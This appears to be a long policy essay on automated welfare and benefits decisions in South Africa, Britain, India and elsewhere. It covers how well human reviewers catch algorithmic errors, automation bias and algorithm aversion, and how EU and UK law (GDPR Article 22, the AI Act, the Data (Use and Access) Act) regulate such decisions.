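In January 2025, Judge Leonard Twala of the High Court in Pretoria found several of the regulations unconstitutional, including those that authorised the bank and database checks. The court agreed with the Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants that the rules led to irrational, arbitrary and unfair refusals of help to millions of people entitled to it. It also found that accepting only online applications affected the rights to equality and social security. The judge thought the system's design had an "ulterior purpose"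 of excluding people (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant system design has ‘ulterior purpose’ to exclude people*), which is more serious than carelessness because better data wouldn't fix it. Gaffley thinks agencies that rely on automated decisions have to monitor whether they meet constitutional requirements, but doesn't take the ruling to mean that such decisions are always unlawful.

The court ordered the government to accept applications in person, gradually increase the grant, and raise the income limit in line with the cost of living. The government appealed. At the hearing on 25 August 2026, the Treasury warned that expanding the grant could cost up to R139 billion a year, and judges asked whether online applications unfairly excluded people without phones or internet access (Damons, 2026, *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*). Three months later, the Supreme Court of Appeal had not ruled,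 and the government was delaying a permanent income support policy until it did (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*).

### Two paydays in one month in Britain

In South Africa, the software misclassified a deposit. Universal Credit had a problem even when everyone agreed that the money was wages. British employers report each employee's pay to the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs. *You reap what you code* (2023), by the charity Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), describes how the Department for Work and Pensions takes these figures directly. The department then adds up the pay a claimant received in a monthly "assessment period", whose dates depend on when she first claimed.

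Suppose a mother's benefit assessment periods began on the last day of each month in 2019, and her employer paid her on the last working day. Her October wages arrived on Thursday 31 October, and her November wages arrived on Friday 29 November because the 30th was a Saturday. Both paydays fell in the period from 31 October to 29 November. The next period ended on 30 December, the day before her December wages arrived, so it contained no pay.

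Suppose also that she takes home £1,000 a month and that her Universal Credit would be £1,200 if she earned nothing. The first £300 she earns in each period does not affect her benefit, and every further pound reduces it by 63p, the rate at the time.

| | Benefit in first period | Benefit in second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One payday in each | £759 | £759 | £1,518 |
| Both paydays in the first | £129 | £1,200 | £1,329 |

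She is £189 worse off, although she has earned the same amount. The loss is 63% of £300, because in a period without wages she has no earnings to set the second £300 against. She also has to live on £129 of benefit for a month, after spending her early wages on the assumption that they had to last until the end of December.

The problem came from how the procedures in this chain interacted, which is what Perrow meant by complexity. Nobody made a clerical error. The employer avoided paying staff late, the tax authority passed on the correct date, and the department added up the payments correctly. An official who saw the two payslips could have counted one of the payments in the following period, but the department maintained that the regulations didn't allow it.

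Four working single mothers, including Danielle Johnson, challenged the department. In June 2020, the Court of Appeal accepted the department's reading of its regulations, under which wages counted in the period when they arrived. But it ruled that failing to make an exception for claimants like them was irrational, which is very hard to prove in English law. The government had defended a simple rule that software could apply to everyone, and had argued that the rule would be difficult and expensive to change. The court thought this couldn't justify large, predictable losses for people who had no control over their paydays.

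After a successful lawsuit, the government changed the regulations in November 2020 so that the department could move a monthly wage into a different period. The change didn't cover people paid every four weeks, who have 13 paydays a year and so must receive two wages in at least one of their 12 periods. One of them, Sharon Pantellerisco, went to court because being paid this way made her subject to a limit on total benefits, but the Court of Appeal ruled for the department in 2021.

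### Mistaken identity in Telangana

The South African and British systems usually had the right person's records. In Telangana, officials decided who could have a ration card for subsidised food using Samagra Vedika, a system that linked about 30 government databases. The databases didn't all share an identity number, so the software compared names, addresses and other details to work out which entries belonged to the same person, a technique called entity resolution.

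Al Jazeera reported in 2024 that Bismillah Bee's family lost its ration card because the system recorded her husband, a rickshaw puller called Syed Ali, as a car owner. The software had apparently confused him with Syed Hyder Ali, who did own a car. The vehicle record was accurate, and the rule against giving subsidised food to car owners was at least defensible, but the link between the two men was false. An official who visited the home before cancelling the card could have seen that there was no car. Instead, people had to prove afterwards that they were entitled to food, and officials often believed the software over their documents.

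Linking more databases increases this risk if any single match can disqualify someone. If each of *k* databases wrongly matches an eligible household with probability *p*, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. With one database and an error rate of one in a thousand, 1,000 of a million eligible households would lose their cards. With 30 equally accurate databases, nearly 30,000 would. The real number might be lower, because someone with a common name is likely to be mismatched repeatedly, which would concentrate the errors on fewer households.

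According to Al Jazeera, Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million cards between 2014 and 2019 and rejected about 142,000 new applications, all without notice. The software may not have caused all of these decisions. In April 2022, India's Supreme Court ordered the state to check the cancelled cards by visiting people. By July, officials had processed 205,734 requests to restore a card and approved 15,471, or 7.5%.

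That is much lower than the proportion of reversals in Michigan, and suggests that many of the cancelled cards belonged to people who didn't qualify. But it is weak evidence about those who had moved, died or given up, and officials who still trusted the software may have rejected some valid requests. Even 7.5% meant that more than 15,000 households had wrongly gone without subsidised food, some for years.

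### The case for linking records

Governments also link their records to help claimants. South Africa introduced its grant during a lockdown, when millions of people had lost their income and couldn't easily visit an office. Caseworkers reading paper bank statements would have taken far longer to pay them. A Universal Credit claimant whose employer reports her wages doesn't have to send in payslips every month, and her benefit rises soon after her wages fall. Regular payroll data can also remove the need for the kind of averaging used in Robodebt.

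Linked records make some fraud harder, since a claimant can't easily hide a job that her employer has reported. They also catch honest mistakes before they grow into large debts. New Zealand's government gave similar reasons for its annual checks. The explanatory note to its *Social Security (Mandatory Reviews) Amendment Bill* presents them as a way to make sure people receive the right amount, with automation reducing the work for front-line staff. According to the Ministry for Regulation's *Regulatory Impact Statement Automated decision making in the welfare system*, the ministry had also automated more of its work to cope with rising demand. Work and Income, the benefits service, blames manual processing and duplication for delays in *Modernising our processes*, and plans to automate more decisions from July 2026 where clear criteria leave no need for discretion.

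These advantages are real, but savings are poor evidence of them. The wider automation package, which included the annual checks, should save NZ$158 million, according to a disclosure statement published by New Zealand's Parliamentary Counsel Office. Some of that could come from less paperwork and fewer overpayments, but an agency also saves money when it wrongly refuses someone. South Africa spends R370 less whether it refuses a woman with a hidden salary or one who was buying medicine for her neighbour. Its government cut the grant's budget by billions of rands as the number of recipients fell. To find out how much of a saving comes from preventing fraud, an agency has to check a sample of the people it refused, using evidence other than the records that led to the refusal.

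## Does human review restore control?

When people complain about automated decisions, governments often promise that a person will check the decisions. An official who had asked about the deposit in South Africa, or visited the family in Telangana, could have corrected the mistake before anyone lost money or food. But officials who can reject a computer's result often accept it, and they are sometimes wrong when they reject it.

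### What a reviewer needs

Suppose the housing agency's software proposes to stop a man's rent support because his income is too high, and an official has to approve the decision. She needs his payslips, the reason for the proposal, and enough time to read them. She needs to know enough to notice that two payslips in one month may cover two months' work. She also needs the authority to overrule the software and keep the payment going. Australia took the authority to overrule software away from its aged care assessors. Disagreeing with the software also must not count against her.

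*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a similar list. It adds that reviewers must know they are allowed to override the system, that their training should include cases the system gets wrong, and that overriding must not damage their careers in an office that measures how many cases they finish.

An official who lacks the evidence, the knowledge to interpret it or the authority to change the result may get little use from the other two. For example, an official with full authority but no payslips has to guess whether the result is right, while one who has the payslips and can read them still can't correct an error if she lacks the authority.

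### Fifty seconds for each decision

If the software makes 10,000 decisions a day and 20 officials review them over seven hours, each official has 500 decisions to review and about 50 seconds for each. If *R* reviewers each work *H* seconds a day and share *N* decisions, they have *RH*/*N* seconds per decision.

In 50 seconds, an official can read a name, a proposed result and perhaps a line of explanation, but she can't telephone an employer. If a proper check takes ten minutes, she can do 42 a day, so the agency would need 239 officials to check every decision. Its 20 officials could check 840 a day, about 8% of the total.

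A daily target also penalises officials for disagreeing with the software, even if no manager objects. Suppose an official takes 40 seconds to approve a decision and ten minutes to reject one, because she has to gather evidence and write down her reasons. If she has to finish all 500, she has time to reject nine. If the software gets 5% of its decisions wrong, she ought to reject 25.

An agency that can't check every decision has to choose which ones to check. If it picks 840 at random, its officials will never see most of the mistakes. If it picks the ones with the lowest confidence scores from the software, they will miss any mistakes among the high-scoring decisions. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on checking AI in public services, points out that oversight depends partly on which results reach the reviewers, not only on the reviewers' competence. The agency could also choose the decisions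 with the most serious consequences. If only 800 of the 10,000 decisions stop or reduce a payment, 20 officials can spend ten minutes on each of those.

### Automation bias

Giving reviewers more time won't help much if they tend to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. This tendency is called automation bias. A reviewer may follow bad advice or miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

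*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues measured how far bad advice can mislead experts. They asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms, each with a suggested answer. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves but told the radiologists that they came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

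| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

These figures compare radiologists' performance with good and bad advice, so they don't show how well the radiologists would have done alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that also measured accuracy without AI. Correct AI suggestions made accurate decisions much more likely, but wrong ones reduced accuracy to well below the unaided level.

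Officials may be less trusting of algorithms. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands in which people decided about a teacher's future. Participants saw a prediction of the teacher's performance and other evidence that contradicted it. Some were told that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. People did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the experiments, including the third, which involved 1,345 civil servants.

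In the second experiment, with 904 people, participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from a person or an algorithm. The civil servants in the third experiment did not do this. They took part soon after the childcare benefits scandal, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination.

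This is good evidence that Dutch officials don't defer to algorithms more than to human experts. It is weaker evidence that they would check an algorithm's predictions carefully, because someone who accepted every prediction without thinking would also treat the algorithm and the expert alike.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited people from Amazon's online marketplace for small paid jobs, who had no stake in tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies in which experts did something close to their normal work found much weaker evidence of bias, or none. The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to check the advice properly. This is only partly reassuring, because an official with a target of 500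 cases a day has some of the same incentives as an online worker who earns more by finishing quickly.

### Why Polish job centres rarely changed a profile

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, explains that the software used 15 items from a computer-based interview along with other information about the person. Staff had to choose from fixed answers even when questions sounded open, such as 22 options for the main obstacle to finding work. About 2% of people went into the first profile, 65% into the second and 33% into the third, which gave them the least chance of getting help.

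Staff could change a profile but accepted it in 99.4% of cases. Many didn't trust the software, so automation bias probably isn't the whole explanation. A government evaluation reported in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* found that 44% of local job centres considered profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% thought the system should change. A government review also found that the system could lead to discrimination. Single mothers, disabled people and people in rural areas were more likely to end up in the third profile.

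Staff may have accepted profiles they disagreed with because they lacked time or worried about what a supervisor would think. They may also have found another way to get the result they wanted. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that profiling was meant to standardise the selection of unemployed people, but front-line practice was less standard than the government intended. A clerk who chooses the answer that leads to the second profile never has to override the third. Staff therefore hardly used their formal power, but the 99.4% figure doesn't measure how much they influenced the results.

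### How child-welfare staff handled wrong scores

Hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse or neglect. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20, based partly on the risk that the authorities will later remove a child from home. If the score for that risk is 18 or higher, the tool marks the report as a "mandatory" investigation, and staff need a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

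The county later discovered that a technical fault had fed some incorrect information into the tool, so staff had seen wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used the fault to test whether people notice when a computer is wrong. The study recalculated the scores and analysed 11,802 reports, excluding those that staff were legally required to investigate.

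Staff investigated 66% of all reports marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those marked that way by mistake. They did better when the fault made a score too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Their judgement appears to have been good. Of the families investigated in this range, social workers later offered services to more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

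The tool still influenced staff, but they did not follow it blindly. Before they had the tool, they investigated 58% of the reports that a correctly working version would have marked as mandatory. Afterwards, they investigated 71% of such reports.

A family wrongly marked "mandatory" still had a better than even chance of being investigated. Some of these investigations may have been warranted for reasons the score didn't cover. When scores were too high but below the top range, staff showed no clear sign of noticing. They seem to have been better at protecting children whose risk the tool underestimated than families whose risk it exaggerated.

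De-Arteaga and colleagues think the staff did well partly because they still took the calls and could open the original records, which were often correct when the score was wrong. The staff had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. They had most of what a reviewer needs, although disagreeing with the score was more trouble than agreeing because it required a supervisor's approval. New staff who have always worked with a score may find it harder to notice when one is wrong. The study can't show which of these conditions mattered most, because it analyzed past events rather than a planned experiment.

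### Experiments with recent AI systems

Newer systems can write explanations and cite sources, which ought to make their answers easier to check. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors answered medical questions alone and then with a large language model, the kind of AI behind modern chatbots. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. Doctors who had been wrong accepted correct advice 77% of the time when it came with a citation that seemed to support it, compared with 34% without one. But doctors who had been right resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time when it came with such a citation, compared with 92% without one.

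A doctor who already found the answer convincing may have been more willing to see the source as supporting it, so the citations may not account for the whole difference. Even so, an explanation can make a reviewer more confident in a bad answer, and it doesn't make her independent of the system.

The results are more encouraging for work like that of a benefits office. If someone doesn't respond to a lawsuit, a court can issue a default judgment for the other side, but somebody should first check that the claim meets the legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), an AI assistant was more accurate than unassisted reviewers on every requirement, and reviewers who used it generally did better than either. They caught most of its wrong recommendations, but not all. The answers were mostly in the documents, so reviewers who doubted the assistant could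 check them.

Pathologists also did well in a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). In 5,264 readings with AI help, they changed a wrong diagnosis to a right one 477 times (9.1%) and a right one to a wrong one 32 times (0.6%). Only 12 readings met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. This number is low both because the AI was seldom wrong and because the pathologists checked it carefully, so a hospital can't use it to predict what would happen with a worse system.

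In another trial, a chatbot prepared information before patients saw a specialist. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for signs that the doctors had copied the chatbot's assessments and found none. Their notes were almost indistinguishable from those of doctors who worked without it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools, but that its size seems to depend on the task, the screen design and whether people have to answer for their decisions. The trials are consistent with this and don't support a single estimate of how often a human reviewer will catch an AI's mistake. An agency can't assume that a result from a hospital will hold in its own office.

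### When reviewers make things worse

People can also reject good advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that it often begins when people see the system make a mistake. They say studies have mostly found it in predictions about future behaviour, where even the best system is sometimes wrong. Studies have found automation bias more often in tasks such as diagnosis, where there is a right answer to find.

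Whether human review improves accuracy depends on how accurate the software is as well as on the reviewers. If officials correct 60% of the software's mistakes but also change 4% of its correct decisions to wrong ones, review improves accuracy only when the software is wrong in more than 6.25% of cases.

| Out of 1,000 decisions | Software wrong in 5% | Software wrong in 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes before review | 50 | 200 |
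| Mistakes corrected | 30 | 120 |
| New mistakes | 38 | 32 |
| Mistakes after review | 58 | 112 |

The same officials remove almost half of the worse system's mistakes but increase the number made with the better one. If the software is wrong in a proportion *e* of cases, reviewers can correct some of those mistakes but can also wrongly overturn some of its correct decisions. They improve accuracy only if *ec* > (1 − *e*)*f*, where *c* is the proportion of mistakes they correct and *f* is the proportion of correct decisions they overturn. As the software improves, reviewers have fewer mistakes to find and more correct decisions to overturn.

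In one experiment, benefits caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles answered difficult questions about benefit rules. Those without help got 49% right. Seeing suggestions from a chatbot that was 96–100% accurate raised this to about 76%, but the caseworkers would have scored at least 20 percentage points more by accepting every suggestion.

Doctors have had similar trouble. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with a language model scored 76% and those without one scored 74%, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a newer trial in which AI did help doctors, but the doctors with AI did not reliably outperform the AI alone.

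*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews evidence that judges in several parts of the United States frequently override a risk tool's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, and often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. A tool that a government introduced to reduce detention and bias can therefore reduce them less than expected, or increase the racial gap.

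Officials can also decide badly without software. Some US caseworkers approve more applications for food assistance than others, and the differences are consistent enough for economists to use them to measure the benefit's effects. An applicant's chances therefore depend partly on which caseworker handles her file. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite decades of research in which statistical models predicted outcomes better than human experts did. An agency that replaces a good model with human judgement may bring back the mistakes officials made before.

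### Dividing the work

An agency could stop asking people to supervise machines if they are bad at it. The philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argue that people become complacent when a system is nearly always right. People stay alert when a system is obviously poor, and they rarely need to step in when it is nearly perfect. Zerilli and colleagues don't believe anyone can remove this tendency, so they look for ways to work around it.

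Zerilli and colleagues mainly propose splitting a decision into parts and giving each part to whichever does it better, a person or a machine. At a border, for example, an automatic gate can check passports while officers and sniffer dogs look for drugs. The officers give their full attention to their own job instead of watching the gate, and the gate should take over its part only if it is clearly more reliable than a person. In many cases, Zerilli and colleagues would prevent people from interfering with the machine's part at all, because interference tends to introduce errors.

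The housing agency could use software to add up a tenant's wages and let officials decide whether the sister who sleeps on his sofa is a member of his household. Officials would have more time for these decisions if they didn't have to approve the wage totals. This seems a much better use of 20 people than having each of them give 500 approvals a day.

Dividing the work gives people more control over some questions at the expense of control over others, and a mistake in one part can spoil the rest. If the wages belong to another man with the same name, the software can add them up correctly and still get the wrong answer. An official who talks to the tenant may be the first to find out, but under a strict division she couldn't do anything about it. Zerilli and colleagues would reply that the software isn't reliable enough for that part of the job. But an agency may not know this until somebody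 with access to both parts notices the mistake.

Software can also leave cases to the reviewer by making no suggestion when it is unsure. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians. Withholding unsure suggestions reduced the harm from wrong suggestions overall, but the clinicians missed more conditions that patients had. The lack of a suggestion can also influence reviewers, perhaps because they take it to mean there is nothing to find.

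### Who gets the blame

Green's concern is that human review can make a bad system acceptable to the public without making it any better. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on government algorithms. Of these, 20 restrict decisions made without any human involvement, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human input. His argument has four steps:

1. These policies let governments use risky algorithms on the condition that people oversee them.
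2. Most research suggests that people can't do this reliably.
3. The policies therefore reassure the public without fixing the algorithms.
4. When something goes wrong, the people who chose the algorithm can blame the person who was supposed to oversee it.

Green finds an example of the first three steps in *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score when sentencing. The court knew that such scores might be inaccurate or biased and relied on judges to use their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have given him the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction in this. A score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so there is no reason to use a score that may never change a sentence.

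A wrongful arrest in Detroit illustrates the fourth step. Police arrested a Black man because facial recognition software had matched him to a suspect, although the match was clearly wrong. The software's suppliers blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The officers had been careless, but the chief and the suppliers had decided to use software that the chief admitted was wrong 96% of the time.

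Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest person can absorb the blame and so protect the system's reputation, even if she had little control over what happened. John Naughton's newspaper column *Moral crumple zones* links the idea to the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the safety driver in an Uber test car.

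The Uber car was driving itself when it killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had been looking at her phone, so she was partly at fault. But Uber had given her a monitoring job of the kind Bainbridge considered close to impossible. A housing official who approves 500 decisions a day is in a similar position, because her name is on all of them but she has time to examine very few.

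Green's second step is too broad. Much of his evidence concerns predictions that nobody can check at the time, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, but many welfare decisions depend on facts about the past. When Michigan's agency finally reviewed its fraud findings, staff reversed about 70% of them, and the reviewers of default judgments caught most of the AI's errors. Green himself mentions the Allegheny study as an exception. People seem able to correct a computer when they have time and can look up the answer.

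His conclusion still applies to any agency that doesn't provide those conditions. He proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm in writing, show evidence that the planned human review works, and get public approval before it starts. If the algorithm is too inaccurate to trust without constant overrides, he would have the agency improve it or stop using it. This puts the responsibility on the people who choose the system, who have more power over the results than any reviewer.

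### Accuracy and control are different goals

Accuracy is how often decisions match a standard, such as the benefit rules. Control is the power to change a decision or the rule behind it. Either can exist without the other. If officials can't override software that is right 99% of the time, they get accurate decisions but have no control over individual cases. A judge who ignores a good risk tool has control but may make worse decisions.

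Many of the experiments measure only accuracy. They can show that doctors would have scored better by accepting all of a model's suggestions, and that may be the right policy for a set of test questions. In an office, though, nobody has the answers in advance. Allegheny County didn't know that its tool was displaying wrong scores, and a rule that staff must always follow the tool would have applied to those scores too. Part of the reason to let people disagree with a system is to protect against faults that nobody has discovered yet. The drawback is that people also spoil some good decisions while the system is working properly.

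Human review cannot correct a bad rule if it only checks whether the system applied the rule accurately. A reviewer who compared the regulations with Universal Credit awards that counted two paydays in one assessment period would have found no mistake, and more thorough software testing would not have given anyone the power to change those regulations.

A reviewer's control isn't the same as the claimant's, however. If the official can lower his award without giving reasons, her discretion leaves him more exposed than the software did. An agency could limit this risk by letting officials restore a payment on their own authority but not stop one. Officials would still make mistakes, but the agency would lose money as a result, rather than a tenant losing his home.

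## What do the laws on automated decisions guarantee?

An agency that offers human review voluntarily can withdraw it when money is short, so claimants can rely on review only if the law requires it. Several governments have passed such laws. They mostly give people information and a human reviewer after the decision, which stays in force during the review.

### Rules that nobody publicly made

The US Constitution forbids the government from taking a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court ruled that New York had to offer welfare recipients a hearing before it stopped their payments. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court let the government stop disability benefits first and hold the full hearing afterwards. It weighed the person's potential loss and the mistakes an extra safeguard would prevent against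 the cost of that safeguard.

The law professor Danielle Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that benefits software undermines these protections because it does two jobs that US law treats separately:

1. An agency that makes a general rule normally has to publish a draft and let the public comment.
2. An agency that applies a rule to one person has to give her notice, reasons and a chance to be heard.
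3. Programmers who turn a policy into code often change it, but the agency treats their work as technical and doesn't publish it.
4. The program then applies the changed rule to everyone, and nobody affected can tell that it has changed.

Citron reported that programmers had built more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits system between 2004 and 2007. One rule denied Medicaid to women with breast or cervical cancer based on income and asset limits that weren't in the law.

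A hearing might not have helped these women. If the program keeps no record of the rules it applied, the hearing officer can examine only its result and may trust it too much. Citron proposed that systems keep such a record and that hearing officers explain in writing why they relied on the computer. She also wanted agencies to publish their code, test it before use and leave decisions that need discretion to people.

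She also criticised how courts count costs. If an expert charges $20,000 to examine a program and the claimant stands to lose $600, the examination looks far too expensive. But if the same fault affects 5,000 people, it costs $4 per person.

Arkansas illustrates Citron's third step. The state lost in court because it had adopted its home-care formula without proper public notice. In Michigan, publishing the code would have helped people more than sending them another letter, because it would have shown that failing to reply could by itself count as fraud.

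### Article 22 of the GDPR

The European Union regulates automated decisions mainly through its privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. The idea is older. A French law of 1978 barred courts from assessing someone's behaviour solely by automated processing, according to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*. Article 22 of the GDPR has four paragraphs:

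1. People have a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing a benefit is a legal effect, and refusing an online loan application is similarly significant.
2. An organisation may still make such a decision if it needs to do so for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises the decision, or if the person explicitly consents.
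3. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision.
4. The organisation may use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity, only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest, and with suitable safeguards.

A housing agency would normally rely on a law to authorise its automated decisions, so the minimum rights in Article 22(3) don't automatically apply to its claimants. That law must contain "suitable measures" to protect them, but each parliament decides what those are. A customer refused a loan may therefore have more definite rights under Article 22 than a tenant refused rent support.

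The word "solely" limits Article 22 further, because the article doesn't apply if an official makes the final decision, however much she relies on the computer. European data protection authorities tried to prevent abuse of this limit. Their 2017 guidelines say that human involvement must be meaningful, not just a token review. An official who confirms every result in a few seconds wouldn't meet that standard. Australia's aged care delegates probably wouldn't either, since they have to accept the funding level the algorithm sets. But a claimant can't easily find out how long an official spent on her file, and given the evidence that reviewers often defer to machines, an official's signature is weak evidence that she considered the case.

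### SCHUFA and the score behind the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts. A person who had been refused a loan asked the agency how it had calculated their score. The agency gave a general outline but called the details a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the lender had made the decision.

The EU Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that a credit score can be an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the credit agency could avoid Article 22 because it hadn't refused the loan, while the lender might be unable to explain a score it hadn't calculated. The court also treated the article's first paragraph as a prohibition, so an organisation needs one of the three exceptions before it automates such a decision, whether or not anyone complains.

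The ruling makes it harder to split a decision between two organisations so that neither is responsible. It could also apply to some public systems. Staff in Polish job centres almost never changed the profile the software assigned, so a court might have treated the profile as the decision. However, the case concerned contracts, and the argument would be weaker for the Dutch childcare model because its scores led to an investigation, not directly to a refusal.

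### Dun & Bradstreet and the right to an explanation

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The GDPR entitled the customer to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled that this required Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had carried out the check, to describe the procedure and principles it had actually applied, so that the customer could understand how it had used their personal data.

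A complex formula isn't enough, because an algorithmic description on its own is not a concise and comprehensible explanation, as the law firm Hogan Lovells notes. The court suggested that a company could tell someone how much different personal data would have changed the result. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests. An Austrian court applied the ruling in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply proper information, Rijo reports.

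An explanation would help in a case like nH Predict, where patients and doctors heard only that the algorithm was proprietary. It would be less help to someone who understands the calculation but objects to the rule.

### Will the EU change Article 22?

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend several EU laws on data. Among other changes, a company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision instead. The member states' governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) and will next negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). Until they agree, the present text remains the law. Hogan Lovells expects some clarification at most, and doesn't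 think the EU will become as permissive as Britain.

### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates systems as well as decisions. It divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. If a software company builds an AI model to assess claims for rent support, the company is the provider and the housing agency is the deployer.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its results correctly. They must also be able to ignore or reverse a result and stop the system safely. The provider has to help them remain aware of automation bias, though awareness alone doesn't eliminate it. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with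 the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These duties cover much of what a reviewer needs, but neither article sets a minimum time for each case. An agency could train 20 officials well and let them reverse any decision, yet still give them 50 seconds for each one. A regulator might, however, decide that "necessary support" includes enough time.

The Act counts a system as high-risk if a public authority uses it to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits, or to reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, they apply from 2 August 2028.

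The AI Act would still probably not cover some of the worst systems, such as Robodebt's averaging and the logic trees in Michigan. Its definition of AI requires a system to infer how to produce its results, and the preamble excludes software that only follows rules written by people. Article 22 can apply to decisions made by simple rules, but not to decisions in which a person is meaningfully involved, while the AI Act can cover both the system and a decision involving a person if the system counts as AI. If an official makes the final decision after consulting a program of fixed rules, neither Article 22 nor the AI Act applies, even if the program's figure is wrong.

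### Britain allows what the EU restricts

Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed its rules on automated decisions by replacing Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes this as a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive framework built on safeguards. Organisations no longer need one of the three exceptions to automate a significant decision, unless they use sensitive data. Decisions about disability benefits would usually involve health data, so the stricter rules would still matter there.

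According to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*, an organisation must tell people that it is using an automated process, and let them make representations, obtain meaningful human intervention and contest the decision. Unlike the safeguards in Article 22(3) of the EU's GDPR, these also cover decisions that a law authorises, although earlier UK legislation already gave benefit claimants a similar right. Ministers can vary or add to the safeguards by regulation.

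Summers (2025) objected in *For AI to serve the public, we need comprehensive reform* that the bill would water down an "imperfect backstop" that had limited which decisions could be fully automated. The criticism is fair because the new safeguards depend on people using them. Under the old rule, an organisation without a valid exception couldn't fully automate a decision. Now it can do so, and a claimant who doesn't understand the letter or is too ill to reply gets no benefit from her right to contest the decision.

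The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces UK privacy law, began consulting on new guidance in March 2026. According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, under the draft, a decision still counts as solely automated unless a human reviewer has real authority, understands the basis of the result and can override it. A statutory code of practice is to follow (Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms*).

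### When the machine only recommends

The British safeguards don't apply when an official is meaningfully involved, even if AI strongly influences her. So a tenant may have a statutory right to contest a decision made by the software, but not a decision made by an official who relied on it. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that an older duty in English public law can fill part of this gap.

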